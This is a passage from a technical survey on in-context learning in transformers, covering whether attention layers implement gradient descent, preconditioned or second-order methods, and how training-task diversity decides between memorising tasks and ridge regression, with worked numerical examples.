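Li and colleagues also calculate how much short keys increase the error. In the example with variances 1 and 4, a layer whose keys have only one entry does best by correcting the direction with variance 4, and the expected error rises from 1.11 to 1.73.

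### Correlated features

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Revisiting the Equivalence of In-Context Learning and Gradient Descent*, examined the conjecture that linear attention implements one step of gradient descent on simple regression tasks. They found that the conjecture relies on strong assumptions, including that the features (the separate entries of an input) are independent of one another. When they relaxed these assumptions, they proved that in-context learning with linear attention resembles preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioner depends on the data's covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how strongly the features vary together. Their experiments supported this result.

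A small change to the worked example shows what correlation does. Give both features a variance of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6. The data then have variance 4 along one diagonal and 1 along the other, so this is the earlier example rotated by 45 degrees. For isotropic tasks Ahn and colleagues' theorem gives the preconditioner

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.415&-0.210\\-0.210&0.415\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries make the gradient for one feature also change the weight of the other. Plain gradient descent has no such entries. If two features usually rise together, the examples support a weight on either of them, and the negative entries prevent the same evidence from being counted twice.

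Independent features alone don't make plain gradient descent the best step. In the unrotated example the features are independent, but their variances differ, so the best step is still preconditioned. Plain gradient descent also requires equal variances in both the features and the tasks, unless the two kinds of inequality cancel.

Whether the preconditioned step counts against the equivalence is a matter of definition. A preconditioned step with a fixed matrix of this kind is a plain gradient step after a change of coordinates, so the layer can still be said to perform gradient descent, in coordinates learned during training. But Mahdavi and colleagues refute the more specific claim that the layer takes the same step as ordinary gradient descent on the raw examples.

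The coordinates stay fixed after training, so the layer can predict poorly when the data change. Suppose we train a layer on variances 1 and 4, then test it on prompts with the two swapped. The multiplier 0.625 now applies to the direction with variance 4 and overshoots, giving an expected squared error of about 15.3, three times the error from always answering zero. A procedure that estimated the variances from each prompt would avoid this problem.

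A longer prompt can do similar damage, because Li and colleagues' layer, like the hand-built one with a fixed $P$, sums over the examples. On isotropic, noise-free data, its best step size is $1/(n+d+1)$. With $d=20$ inputs and $n=30$ examples, the best layer reduces the error to 41 per cent of the error from always answering zero. If the same layer is given eighty examples, its error rises to 97 per cent by the same algebra, whereas a layer trained on eighty would reduce it to 21 per cent. When Li and colleagues trained single layers on prompts of many different lengths, linear attention was less consistent on longer prompts than H3, one of the state-space models, which combine tokens by a weighted running sum instead of comparing every pair.

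Li and colleagues prove that, when the examples are interchangeable, the best single H3 layer achieves the same loss as one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The result therefore does not require attention. Any layer that can multiply inputs by targets, sum the products, and apply a matrix to the sum might achieve the same loss. H3 can also give the examples different weights, and it outperformed linear attention when the task drifted during the prompt.

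### Attention that is not linear

Mahdavi and colleagues also experimented with softmax attention and found that the approximation to gradient descent improved as the number of heads increased. They describe this part of their work as an empirical exploration, so no theorem supports it.

Ahn and colleagues do have a theorem for a different nonlinearity. They replace each inner product with its ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. If the data is isotropic and one row of the layer's weights is zero, the best matrices have the same form as in the linear case, except that the step size is larger.

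The similarity is more in the weights than in the computation. In their solution, the ReLU removes every example whose input has a positive inner product with the query, about half of them. The rest contribute as they would in a gradient step. But which half remains depends on the query, so no single updated weight vector accounts for the answers to all queries. This layer therefore isn't equivalent to gradient descent on a linear model by Shen and colleagues' definition.

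### From the best weights to trained weights

A theorem about the minimum of the loss describes the best possible layer, but the loss is not convex even for one layer, so gradient descent has no general guarantee of reaching that minimum. According to Mahankali and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to a global minimum for a single linear attention layer. *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) proves a similar convergence for tasks that come from a finite list and average to zero, provided that training starts from suitable weights.

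Li and colleagues checked the minimum by experiment. They trained one-layer models on problems with twenty inputs, for 10,000 updates on batches of 128 prompts, and the test errors lay on the predicted curves. But they trained each model twenty times from different random starts and reported the lowest error. For tasks with unequal variances, they used more runs to make sure they found the best model. The experiment confirms that ordinary training can reach the gradient step, but doesn't show how often a single run does.

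The guarantee may be harder to obtain for other data. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) study sequences in which each state depends on the one before. They derive a formula for the best single linear layer, but only after enlarging the space of parameters beyond the layer's own weights. They also prove that recovering actual transformer weights from such a solution is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

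### Targets that are not linear

Mahankali and colleagues change the targets as well. They keep the inputs isotropic but replace $w^{\top}x$ with a nonlinear function $f(x)$, drawn separately for each prompt. The distribution of functions must stay the same when the inputs are rotated, and $f$ must be as likely as $-f$. A neural network of any depth meets both conditions if its first and last layers have random Gaussian weights. They prove that the best linear attention layer still takes one step of gradient descent on linear regression, though possibly with a different step size.

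They infer that the distribution of the targets affects the learned algorithm less than the distribution of the inputs does. That is true of this layer because it can't do anything else. The symmetry argument requires only that the data be equally likely with the sign of every target reversed, and it removes all terms except the gradient step, even if a linear model is unsuitable for the data.

Both of Mahankali and colleagues' conditions hold when the target is the squared length of the input, with a plus or minus sign that stays the same throughout a prompt. A single example reveals the sign, which is enough to answer every query correctly. But the best linear fit is zero, because inputs $x$ and $-x$ have the same target. The step size in the theorem is therefore also zero, and the layer outputs 0 for every query. It still "implements one step of gradient descent" in the theorem's sense,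 but it has learned nothing from the prompt. A proof that a layer takes a gradient step on some implicit model is therefore no evidence that the implicit model suits the task.

### Inputs that depend on the task or the query

The theorems of Ahn, Mahankali, Mahdavi and their colleagues assume that the inputs are independent of the task vector, which is different from assuming that the features are independent. Li and colleagues replace this assumption with a weaker one, that all odd-order moments of the inputs and the task vector are zero, meaning that any product of an odd number of their entries averages to zero. The noise must satisfy a similar condition. Under these conditions, they prove that the best linear attention layer still achieves exactly the same loss as one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

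In one of their two examples, each input has mean $\alpha w$, so it tends slightly to point along the task vector $w$. The earlier symmetry fails here because reversing $w$ alone would produce inputs that no longer fit the task, but reversing $w$ and all the inputs together works. This leaves the targets, the right answer and the gradient term unchanged, while the two unwanted terms change sign. Their products with the rest of the error therefore average to zero, as before.

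The other case imitates retrieval, in which a system searches a collection for examples that resemble the query and puts them in the prompt. Each example input has correlation $\alpha$ with the query. When the input dimension $d$ is large and $\alpha$ is small, these examples reduce the error as much as about $\alpha^2d+1$ times as many unselected ones. With $d=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this doubles the effective number of examples. One hundred noise-free examples then reduce the error to about a third, instead of a half, of the error from always answering zero. Li and colleagues offer this as one reason why language models can learn from fewer examples than classical regression needs.

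In the extreme case $\alpha=1$, every example has the same input as the query, so the prompt contains the right answer and the layer would only have to copy it. But the gradient step multiplies each target by the inner product of the example with the query, which here is the query's squared length. This varies from prompt to prompt, and no fixed step size can cancel the variation. Li and colleagues find that an error of about 2 remains however many examples there are. That is small compared with the initial error, which equals the number of inputs, but a method that looked up the matching example would make no error.

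### Tasks that do not average to zero

These proofs depend most on the assumption that $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. This is an odd assumption to make about language, where prompts with favourable film reviews labelled "positive" are far more common than prompts with them labelled "negative". The corresponding case in regression is a task vector with a nonzero mean $\mu$.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove that linear attention alone has an irreducible error in this case, meaning that no choice of its weights can reach the best achievable error. The gap already appears with one input of variance 1 and no noise. Every target is $wx_i$, so each sum that the layer can form is a multiple of $S$, the average squared input in the prompt. $S$ has mean 1 but varies from prompt to prompt, so any estimate of $w$ that the layer computes varies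 too. The layer's lowest expected squared error is $2w^2/(n+2)$, which it reaches with the gradient step from zero.

This error depends on the size of $w$, not on its distance from its mean. If $w$ has mean 10 and variance 1, the expected squared error after ten examples is 16.8. Ignoring the examples and always using a weight of 10 would give an error of 1, and one gradient step from 10 would give 0.17. More examples reduce the layer's error, but more heads would not, because every head works with multiples of the same $S$.

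Zhang and colleagues remove the gap by adding a linear multi-layer perceptron, a feed-forward component without its usual nonlinearity. They show that the combined block comes close to the best achievable error and corresponds to one step of gradient descent with a learned starting point. The perceptron can add a fixed multiple of the query input to the prediction, regardless of the examples. In the calculation above, it would add $10x_q$, and attention would correct only the remainder.

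Von Oswald and colleagues' construction already had a place for such a starting point in the lower entry of the query token. Ahn and colleagues and Mahankali and colleagues always set that entry to zero in their training problems, so the prompt format, rather than training, fixed the starting point of gradient descent at zero. This did no harm as long as the tasks averaged to zero.

In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Hannagan and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work established the connection mainly for tasks with zero mean and for gradient descent that starts from zero. They study how well linear attention with several heads approximates gradient descent when the mean is not zero. The algebra for the one-input example supports the title's claim, since the layer can reproduce a gradient step from the mean with an initial guess but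 not without one.

A pretrained language model's zero-shot answer is the natural counterpart of the initial guess, and it is often already good. Anyone who claims that the model learns from its prompt by gradient descent must therefore specify where the descent starts as well as which steps it takes.

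## Whether deeper transformers use gradient descent or a faster method

If every layer of a transformer took one gradient step, a twelve-layer network would take twelve steps on each prompt. Gradient descent often needs hundreds of steps to solve a regression problem, yet trained networks of about this depth solve such problems almost exactly. Their layers may therefore be using a method that needs fewer steps.

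Many methods end at the same least-squares answer, so the final predictions reveal little about which one a transformer uses. The methods differ in how fast they get there, so researchers read out a prediction after each layer and track how quickly the error falls. They also use badly conditioned data, in which the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest of these variances to the smallest. Gradient descent slows down roughly in proportion to $\kappa$, while some other methods hardly slow down. Researchers also probe the hidden vectors to find the layer at which an intermediate quantity becomes available.

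### GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear transformers of several depths and found that $K$ layers generally did better than $K$ steps of plain gradient descent. A variant that they call GD++ described the trained networks much better. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also changes every input, including the query:

$$x_j\;\leftarrow\;(I-\gamma X^{\top}X)\,x_j .$$

The hand-built layer left the inputs unchanged because the relevant block of its value matrix was zero. GD++ makes that block nonzero, so one attention head can both transform the inputs and perform the gradient descent step.

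The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. With $\gamma=0.5$, the sums become 0.25 and about 0.09, and the condition number falls from 10 to 2.8. On the original inputs, a gradient descent step of size 1 on the summed error removes all the error in the first direction and 10 per cent in the second. On the transformed inputs, a step of size 4 removes all the error in the first direction and 36 per cent in the second.

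GD++ computes $X^{\top}X$ from the prompt, so it would shrink whichever direction has the larger variance. A single layer's preconditioner fails if the variances swap, because it stays fixed after training.

Von Oswald and colleagues first tested a network that applied the same layer twice. Early in training it resembled plain gradient descent. By the end it matched GD++ with two tuned parameters, $\eta$ and $\gamma$, including on inputs from outside the training range. Averaging its weights with hand-built GD++ weights left the loss unchanged. They also tested a network with five layers that had separate weights. Its predictions again agreed almost perfectly with GD++, which now needed a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The evidence for five layers therefore comes from matching predictions, which is weaker than matching weights.

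### What training favours in a deep linear network

Ahn and colleagues ask whether theory predicts such solutions. They restrict each layer to a single free matrix $A_\ell$ and prove that $L$ layers then take exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. *Context Collapse* points out that the training loss of such a network equals the expected squared error of the prediction after the last step. Training therefore searches for the $L$ matrices that make the best $L$-step procedure.

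For two layers, isotropic data and symmetric matrices, Ahn and colleagues prove that some global minimum has diagonal matrices, which implement gradient descent with a separate step size for each input. For more layers, they prove only that if the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the tasks have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, the loss has critical points at which every $A_\ell$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The gradient is zero at a critical point, so training could stop there, but the point need not be a minimum. Strictly, the theorem shows only that the gradient becomes arbitrarily small among weights of this form. When they also let the layers transform the inputs, they find critical points that combine preconditioned steps with a rescaling like the one in GD++, and on isotropic data this combination is exactly GD++.

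They then trained three-layer networks on problems with five inputs, whose variances ranged from 0.0625 to 1. The loss fell almost to zero, and the matrices approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, as the theorem suggests. In the networks that could transform their inputs, the steps grew from layer to layer, as in the small example above. Ahn and colleagues also show that the loss can have other critical points, but they do not know which algorithms those correspond to. Each training run used one covariance matrix for all its prompts, so a fixed preconditioner was enough.

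### The best match changes with size

Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of standard softmax transformers with those of textbook methods. On noise-free problems with eight input variables, a sixteen-layer network agreed closely with least squares, even when the prompt held fewer than eight examples. With so few examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the shortest one, which least squares conventionally selects.

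The algorithm that best matched a network's behavior depended on the network's size. For one-layer networks it was a single gradient step, though the match was still poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares. Widening the hidden vectors produced a similar shift. The one-layer result is roughly what the theory of Mahankali and colleagues suggests, although that theory concerns linear attention.

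The deeper networks may still have been using gradient descent. The reference methods included one gradient step on all the examples and one pass of single-example steps, but not several steps on all the examples. Taking several steps also brings the weights closer to the least-squares solution. Stopping early leaves the weights too small in the directions where the inputs vary least, much as ridge regression does. A three-layer network that took three gradient steps might therefore have been classified as "ridge" in this comparison.

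The probes also don't show which method the transformer uses. On problems with four inputs, Akyürek and colleagues could recover $X^{\top}y$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. The probes recovered $X^{\top}y$ much less well from a control network that was always given the same task, so they probably detected something specific to in-context learning. But gradient descent and the ridge formula both use $X^{\top}y$ and both end with a weight vector. Distinguishing them would require probing for a quantity that only one of them computes.

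### The case for a second-order method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deep transformers use a second-order method, one that takes account of the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Their main example is iterative Newton, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S=X^{\top}X$:

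$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^{\top}y,$$

starting from a small multiple of $S$. Rearranging the update gives

$$I-M_{k+1}S=(I-M_kS)^2 .$$

Each iteration therefore squares the fraction of the error that remains, while a gradient step multiplies it by a constant. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 2 and 4, $S=5$ and $X^{\top}y=10$. If $M_0=0.1$, the starting weight is 1, half the correct value. The table compares Newton's method with gradient descent from the same starting weight. Gradient descent uses a step size of 0.2, which halves the error each time.

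| Steps taken | Weight, gradient descent | Weight, iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent would need fifteen steps to match four Newton iterations, and the number of steps needed roughly doubles with each further Newton iteration. To reach an error $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, while iterative Newton needs on the order of $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$.

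To see whether a transformer converges at the rate of gradient descent or of Newton's method, Fu and colleagues trained a twelve-layer GPT-2-type network on noise-free problems with twenty inputs and up to forty examples. They then froze the network and trained a new read-out for each layer, so that every layer gave a prediction. For each layer, they found the number of Newton iterations whose errors on the same prompts had the highest cosine similarity with the layer's errors, and they did the same for gradient steps.

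Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers had essentially reached the least-squares solution. The evidence for Newton's method comes mainly from how quickly the layers progress, because the overall similarity scores, 0.991 for Newton and 0.957 for gradient descent, are too close to be strong evidence.

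The same measurements gave different results for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a limited memory. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and its errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time. This makes it less likely that the measurements would indicate Newton's algorithm for every network that solves regression.

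Fu and colleagues also ran a harder test with badly conditioned data. They gave half the directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and chose the directions at random for every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for the difference. The transformer still performed like about 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on isotropic data, whereas gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

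That figure somewhat understates what gradient descent can do, since training could give each layer its own step size. Suppose $\kappa=100$ and we want to reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial value for any variances in that range. A constant step size equal to the reciprocal of the largest variance takes 688 steps. A standard calculation shows that the best possible sequence of step sizes takes 38, which is still too many for twelve layers at one step each.

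The argument that transformers use Newton's method is less secure than the argument that they don't use gradient descent. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations with $k+8$ layers. It needn't store the matrix $M$, because each token holds the product $Mx_i$, so the hidden vectors need only grow in proportion to the number of inputs. This fits their finding that 32 or 64 entries were enough for twenty inputs. But twelve layers of this construction would complete only four iterations, not 21, and the proof uses a different form of attention from the trained network, so the trained network isn't using this construction. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also matched the transformer's progress from layer to layer, and Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method.

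### GD++ is also a second-order method

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) removed much of the apparent conflict by proving that GD++, with suitable settings, converges at the same rate as iterative Newton.

We can see why by following the error in one direction, where the squared inputs sum to $\lambda$. A plain gradient step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta\lambda$, so after $L$ steps the initial error has been multiplied by a polynomial of degree $L$ in $\lambda$. This polynomial equals 1 at $\lambda=0$ and must stay near zero over the whole range of $\lambda$ in the data, and a wide range requires a high degree. GD++ replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$ at every layer, which triples the degree of the next step's factor. Five layers of plain gradient descent give degree 5, five Newton iterations give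 64, and five layers of GD++ give 121.

Fu and colleagues say in a later version of their paper that this result supports their claim. The result equally supports von Oswald and colleagues, who proposed GD++. Both groups described the same fast convergence, which von Oswald and colleagues saw as an improved gradient descent and Fu and colleagues saw as an alternative to it.

Vladymyrov and colleagues also found a problem that GD++ handles poorly. They gave each prompt its own noise level, so the best ridge penalty varied between prompts and the network had to estimate it. GD++ in effect used roughly the same average noise level for every prompt. Less restricted linear transformers outperformed GD++ and several baselines built from ridge regression, and networks with diagonal matrices did as well as those with full ones.

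In a diagonal network, four numbers describe a layer. Two of them control the gradient step and the change to the inputs, as in GD++. A third lets the targets influence the inputs, which has an effect similar to momentum, a technique that adds part of the previous step to the next. The fourth, $\omega$, rescales the targets:

$$y_i\;\leftarrow\;\Big(1+\omega\sum_j y_j^2\Big)\,y_i .$$

If $\omega$ is negative, the layer shrinks its predictions when the targets are large. This is useful because noise makes targets larger on average, and predictions should be closer to zero when the prompt is noisier. For $n$ examples with isotropic inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weights by roughly $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. With twenty examples, this factor is 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 0.5 when $\sigma^2 = 20$.

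The symmetry argument for single layers does not exclude this term, because the term contains three targets and so changes sign when the targets do. It has no effect in a single layer because the query's own entry starts at zero. Deeper transformers can therefore perform operations that have no counterpart in one gradient step.

### Functions that are not linear

Adding layers alone does not let linear attention fit curves. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that at every layer of a linear transformer, the target entries remain linear combinations of the original inputs and targets. The coefficients can depend on the prompt in complicated ways, but the network cannot reproduce the square of an input on a long prompt, for example.

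One remedy is to pass the inputs through a feed-forward network first. Von Oswald and colleagues tried this on sine waves of random height and phase, with ten examples from each wave. A feed-forward network followed by one attention layer gave almost the same curves as a feed-forward network whose last layer they adjusted by one gradient step.

The other remedy is to change how attention compares inputs. Functional gradient descent updates a whole function $f$ instead of a list of weights. It uses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a measure of similarity between two inputs, to spread the error at each example to similar inputs:

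$$f(x)\;\leftarrow\;f(x)+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,k(x_i,x).$$

Functional gradient descent with the plain inner product as its kernel is ordinary gradient descent on a linear model. Suppose the examples are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which lie on the curve $y=x^2$, and the query is 3, so the right answer is 9. One step from $f=0$ with $\eta=1$ predicts $\frac12(3-3)=0$ with the inner product and $\frac12(9+9)=9$ with the kernel $k(x,x')=(xx')^2$. An attention layer that squared its inner products would compute the second sum.

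*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (2023) proves more generally that a transformer can take gradient steps in the space of functions defined by a kernel if the nonlinearity in its attention layer matches that kernel. If the same kernel also generated the data, the predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of layers increases. In experiments, the matching nonlinearity was the most accurate. Several attention heads can combine several kernels. The paper also identifies a critical point of the training loss at which the transformer alternates functional gradient steps with changes to the inputs, much like GD++.

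For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* uses one function for each class and turns their values into probabilities with a softmax. All the functions start at zero, so with three classes each has probability 1/3. The size of each example's effect on the first gradient step depends on the step size times the example's similarity to the query. The step raises the query's score for the example's class by 2/3 of that product and lowers its scores for the other two classes by 1/3 of it. One attention layer can add up these changes from all the examples, for any kernel. A second step would be harder, because the probabilities would no longer all be 1/3 and the network would have to calculate them for each example.

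### What "gradient descent" still excludes

The narrow versions of the claim do not fit many of the results. Plain gradient descent with one step per layer does not describe even von Oswald and colleagues' own multi-layer networks. Gradient descent with fixed preconditioners describes Ahn and colleagues' restricted networks well, but it cannot explain Fu and colleagues' results on data whose directions change with every prompt, unless each layer somehow performs many steps.

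Allowing the network to transform its inputs removes the conflict with those results, but also most of the difference between gradient descent and Newton's method. For linear transformers, the claim is then nearly a tautology. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer maintains a linear model for any weights, including random ones, and with diagonal weights they can write the updates as a complicated form of gradient descent with momentum. A network can therefore fit that description without having learned anything. Training determines the particular numbers in the updates, so a useful claim would have to specify those numbers, or at least the rate at which the error falls.

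Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one functional gradient step from zero is also kernel smoothing, a statistical method from the 1960s that predicts by adding up the known targets, weighted by similarity. They argue that deeper networks differ because later layers work on the errors that earlier layers leave behind. This step-by-step correction of errors is probably the most defensible meaning of "gradient descent" for a deep transformer. It still excludes some procedures, such as comparing the examples with a stored list of tasks from training and picking the one that fits best.

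## How training data decide which algorithm appears

If a transformer was trained on only a few regression tasks, it can answer a prompt without fitting a line to the examples, by storing the tasks and using the ones that agree with the examples. The same network can learn this method from one set of training tasks and ridge regression from another. This is the main evidence for the training-distribution explanation, the view that a model's training data determine whether it learns in context and by which algorithm.

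### Averaging over the training tasks

Suppose a network can compute any function of its prompt, and training brings its squared error as low as possible. For each prompt, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the targets that could follow. Several tasks could have produced the same examples, so this mean is an average over all the training tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, use this principle to work out the best predictor for any set of regression tasks. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ it is

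$$\hat y=\sum_w p(w\mid\text{examples})\;w^{\top}x_q,\qquad p(w\mid\text{examples})\;\propto\;p(w)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w^{\top}x_i)^2\Big),$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of training prompts that come from task $w$. If the tasks form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.

In a problem with one input and noise of variance 1, suppose the prompt contains a single example with $x=1$ and a target of 0.5. If the only training tasks are $w=1$ and $w=-1$, their predictions miss the target by 0.5 and 1.5. The tasks are therefore weighted in the ratio 0.88 to 0.32, which gives an average $w$ of 0.46. If the training tasks come from a standard Gaussian distribution instead, the average is the ridge estimate with a penalty of 1, which is half the target, or 0.25.

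| Observed target | Estimate of $w$, tasks 1 and −1 | Estimate of $w$, Gaussian tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 1.5 |

The architecture can be the same in both cases. One gradient step from zero with a step size of 0.5 also gives exactly the values in the Gaussian column. The other column would need a step size of 0.92 for the smaller target and 0.33 for the larger, so no single step size produces it.

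The two predictors differ most on a task absent from training. If the true weight is 2 and ten examples at $x=1$ all have the target 2, the ridge estimate is 1.82 and moves towards 2 with more examples. The two-task average stays at 1 regardless of the number of examples, because it includes only the two training tasks.

The architecture limits which algorithms training can produce. On the single-example prompts above, one linear attention layer can do no better than multiply the target by a constant. The best constant is one half for both sets of tasks, because both have mean 0 and variance 1. With the tasks 1 and −1, the layer's expected squared error is 0.50, while the weighted average reaches 0.45. The layer therefore learns the same gradient step from both sets of tasks, and only a more flexible network can learn a different algorithm from each.

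### From stored tasks to ridge regression

Raventós and colleagues tested how many tasks a transformer must be trained on before it can solve new ones. They drew $M$ task vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and trained a network only on those tasks. Every training prompt had fresh inputs and fresh noise, so the network could memorize the tasks but not the prompts. Each problem had eight input variables, up to sixteen examples and a noise variance of 0.25. The main network was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers and softmax attention.

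They compared its predictions with those of two reference methods. The first, which later work calls the memorizing predictor, is the weighted average above, taken over the $M$ training tasks. It has the lowest possible error on those tasks. The second is ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25, the best predictor for tasks drawn from the whole Gaussian distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the memorizing predictor, and the network did well on those tasks but badly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved less like the memorizing predictor and more like ridge regression, and at the largest numbers it solved new tasks almost as well as ridge. The change was gradual, so it does not by itself mark a boundary between two algorithms.

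To look for a threshold in the number of tasks, the researchers trained on more prompts without adding tasks. More training on the same tasks should help a network memorize them, and it did below about 16,000 ($2^{14}$) tasks. Above about 33,000 ($2^{15}$) tasks, extra training moved the predictions closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks. The threshold stayed between these two values whether they enlarged the batches or doubled the number of training steps. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the standard training run contained 128 million prompts, about 3,900 from each task, yet the network was less accurate on these tasks than it would have been if it had memorized them.

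One possible explanation is that the network memorizes the training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored task with a Gaussian distribution centered on it, using the width that worked best on new tasks. With a moderate number of training tasks, the transformer still outperformed this predictor. They also tested the transformer on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks it failed on these, as the memorizing predictor does, but with $2^{15}$ it did as well as ridge regression.

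The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks for eight inputs to $2^{16}$ for thirty-two. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover all directions, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and making that network deeper or wider raised the threshold. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

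In a further experiment, the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, in which most weights are near zero and a few are large. Networks trained on enough tasks approached the best predictor for that distribution, which isn't ridge regression. A transformer that ran the same least-squares procedure, such as gradient descent on squared error, regardless of its training could not have matched the best predictor in both cases.

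### How many tasks one linear layer needs

In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove an error bound for a single linear attention layer. They write the layer directly as one step of preconditioned gradient descent, so training only has to find the $d\times d$ preconditioner, and they use each training task once. If the inputs vary equally in all $d$ directions, the gap between the layer's error and that of the best possible layer shrinks roughly as $d^2/T$, where $T$ is the number of tasks. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, far fewer tasks are enough, because the preconditioner hardly matters in the other directions.

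This bound shows how many tasks are needed to tune the gradient step. It cannot show when a network switches from memorizing to gradient descent, because Wu and colleagues' model takes a gradient step whatever the data. They also prove that the tuned layer is not the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is ridge regression, but that its error is of the same order as ridge regression's when test prompts are about as long as training prompts.

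That seems to conflict with the earlier noise-free example, in which the best layer left an error of 5.2 and least squares left none. The results differ because Wu and colleagues assume that the signal is not much stronger than the noise. With ten inputs, ten examples and noise as strong as the signal, the best layer leaves an error of 6.8 and ridge regression leaves about 6.3. Noise limits every method here, so the architecture adds little error.

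Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, find a transition in a linear layer trained on repeated tasks from a list of $k$. The layer does well on the training tasks but poorly on new ones when $k$ is small relative to the input dimension $d$, and does well on both when $k$ is large. Their theory applies when $d$ is very large, with $k$ and the prompt length growing in proportion to $d$ and the number of training prompts growing as $d^2$.

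A linear layer cannot store a list of tasks, but it seems to "memorize" them through its preconditioner. Under Li and colleagues' formula for the best preconditioner, the step is zero in any direction in which the training tasks do not vary. Suppose there are two inputs and every training task puts a weight of zero on the second. The layer's estimate of that weight then stays at zero whatever examples it receives, even on the new task $w=(0,1)$. With fewer training tasks than inputs, there is always at least one such direction. The layer still takes a preconditioned gradient step, but the preconditioner depends on the training tasks.

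Lu and colleagues set out to explain Raventós and colleagues' results, and the two studies agree that the required number of tasks grows in proportion to the number of inputs, though the factor of proportionality is very different. Raventós and colleagues' main network needed about 2,000 tasks per input, probably because a deep softmax network can store individual tasks, so it can keep memorizing much longer than a layer that records only the directions in which tasks vary. Lu and colleagues report that the scaling they derive also holds in experiments with full transformers.

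### Copying a label or recalling it

In classification, a network often either reads the answer from the prompt or recalls it from training. Suppose each prompt shows several labeled items and ends with an item to classify. If each item always has the same label in training, the network can memorize the labels and ignore the examples. Researchers call this in-weights learning. If the item to classify also appears among the examples, the network can copy its label from there, even if it never saw the item in training.

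In *Data distributional properties drive emergent in-context learning in transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used a character-recognition task to study which data favour copying. According to Raventós and colleagues, in-context learning emerged only if the data were bursty and contained rare classes. Bursty data repeat the same few classes within a prompt, so the examples are likely to contain the answer. Rare classes matter because a network gets too little practice on each one to memorise its label easily.

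Both properties occur in ordinary text. A surname may appear twenty times in one article and in none of a thousand others, and a few words are very common while most are rare. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, interpret the work of Chan and colleagues and a follow-up as evidence that such skewed frequencies help in-context learning up to a point and then harm it. A moderate skew leaves many rare classes for which copying is useful, alongside common classes that the network can memorize. With an extreme skew, a few common classes make up most of the training data, so the network gains little from learning anything else.

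*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (Reddy, 2023) uses a simplified model to explain why copying depends on the data in this way and why it appears suddenly during training. The usual candidate for the mechanism is an induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it.

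Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, work out the best form of copying when items are noisy. The network cannot look for an exact match, so it weights each label in the prompt by how close its item $\tilde w_i$ is to the query item $\tilde w_q$:

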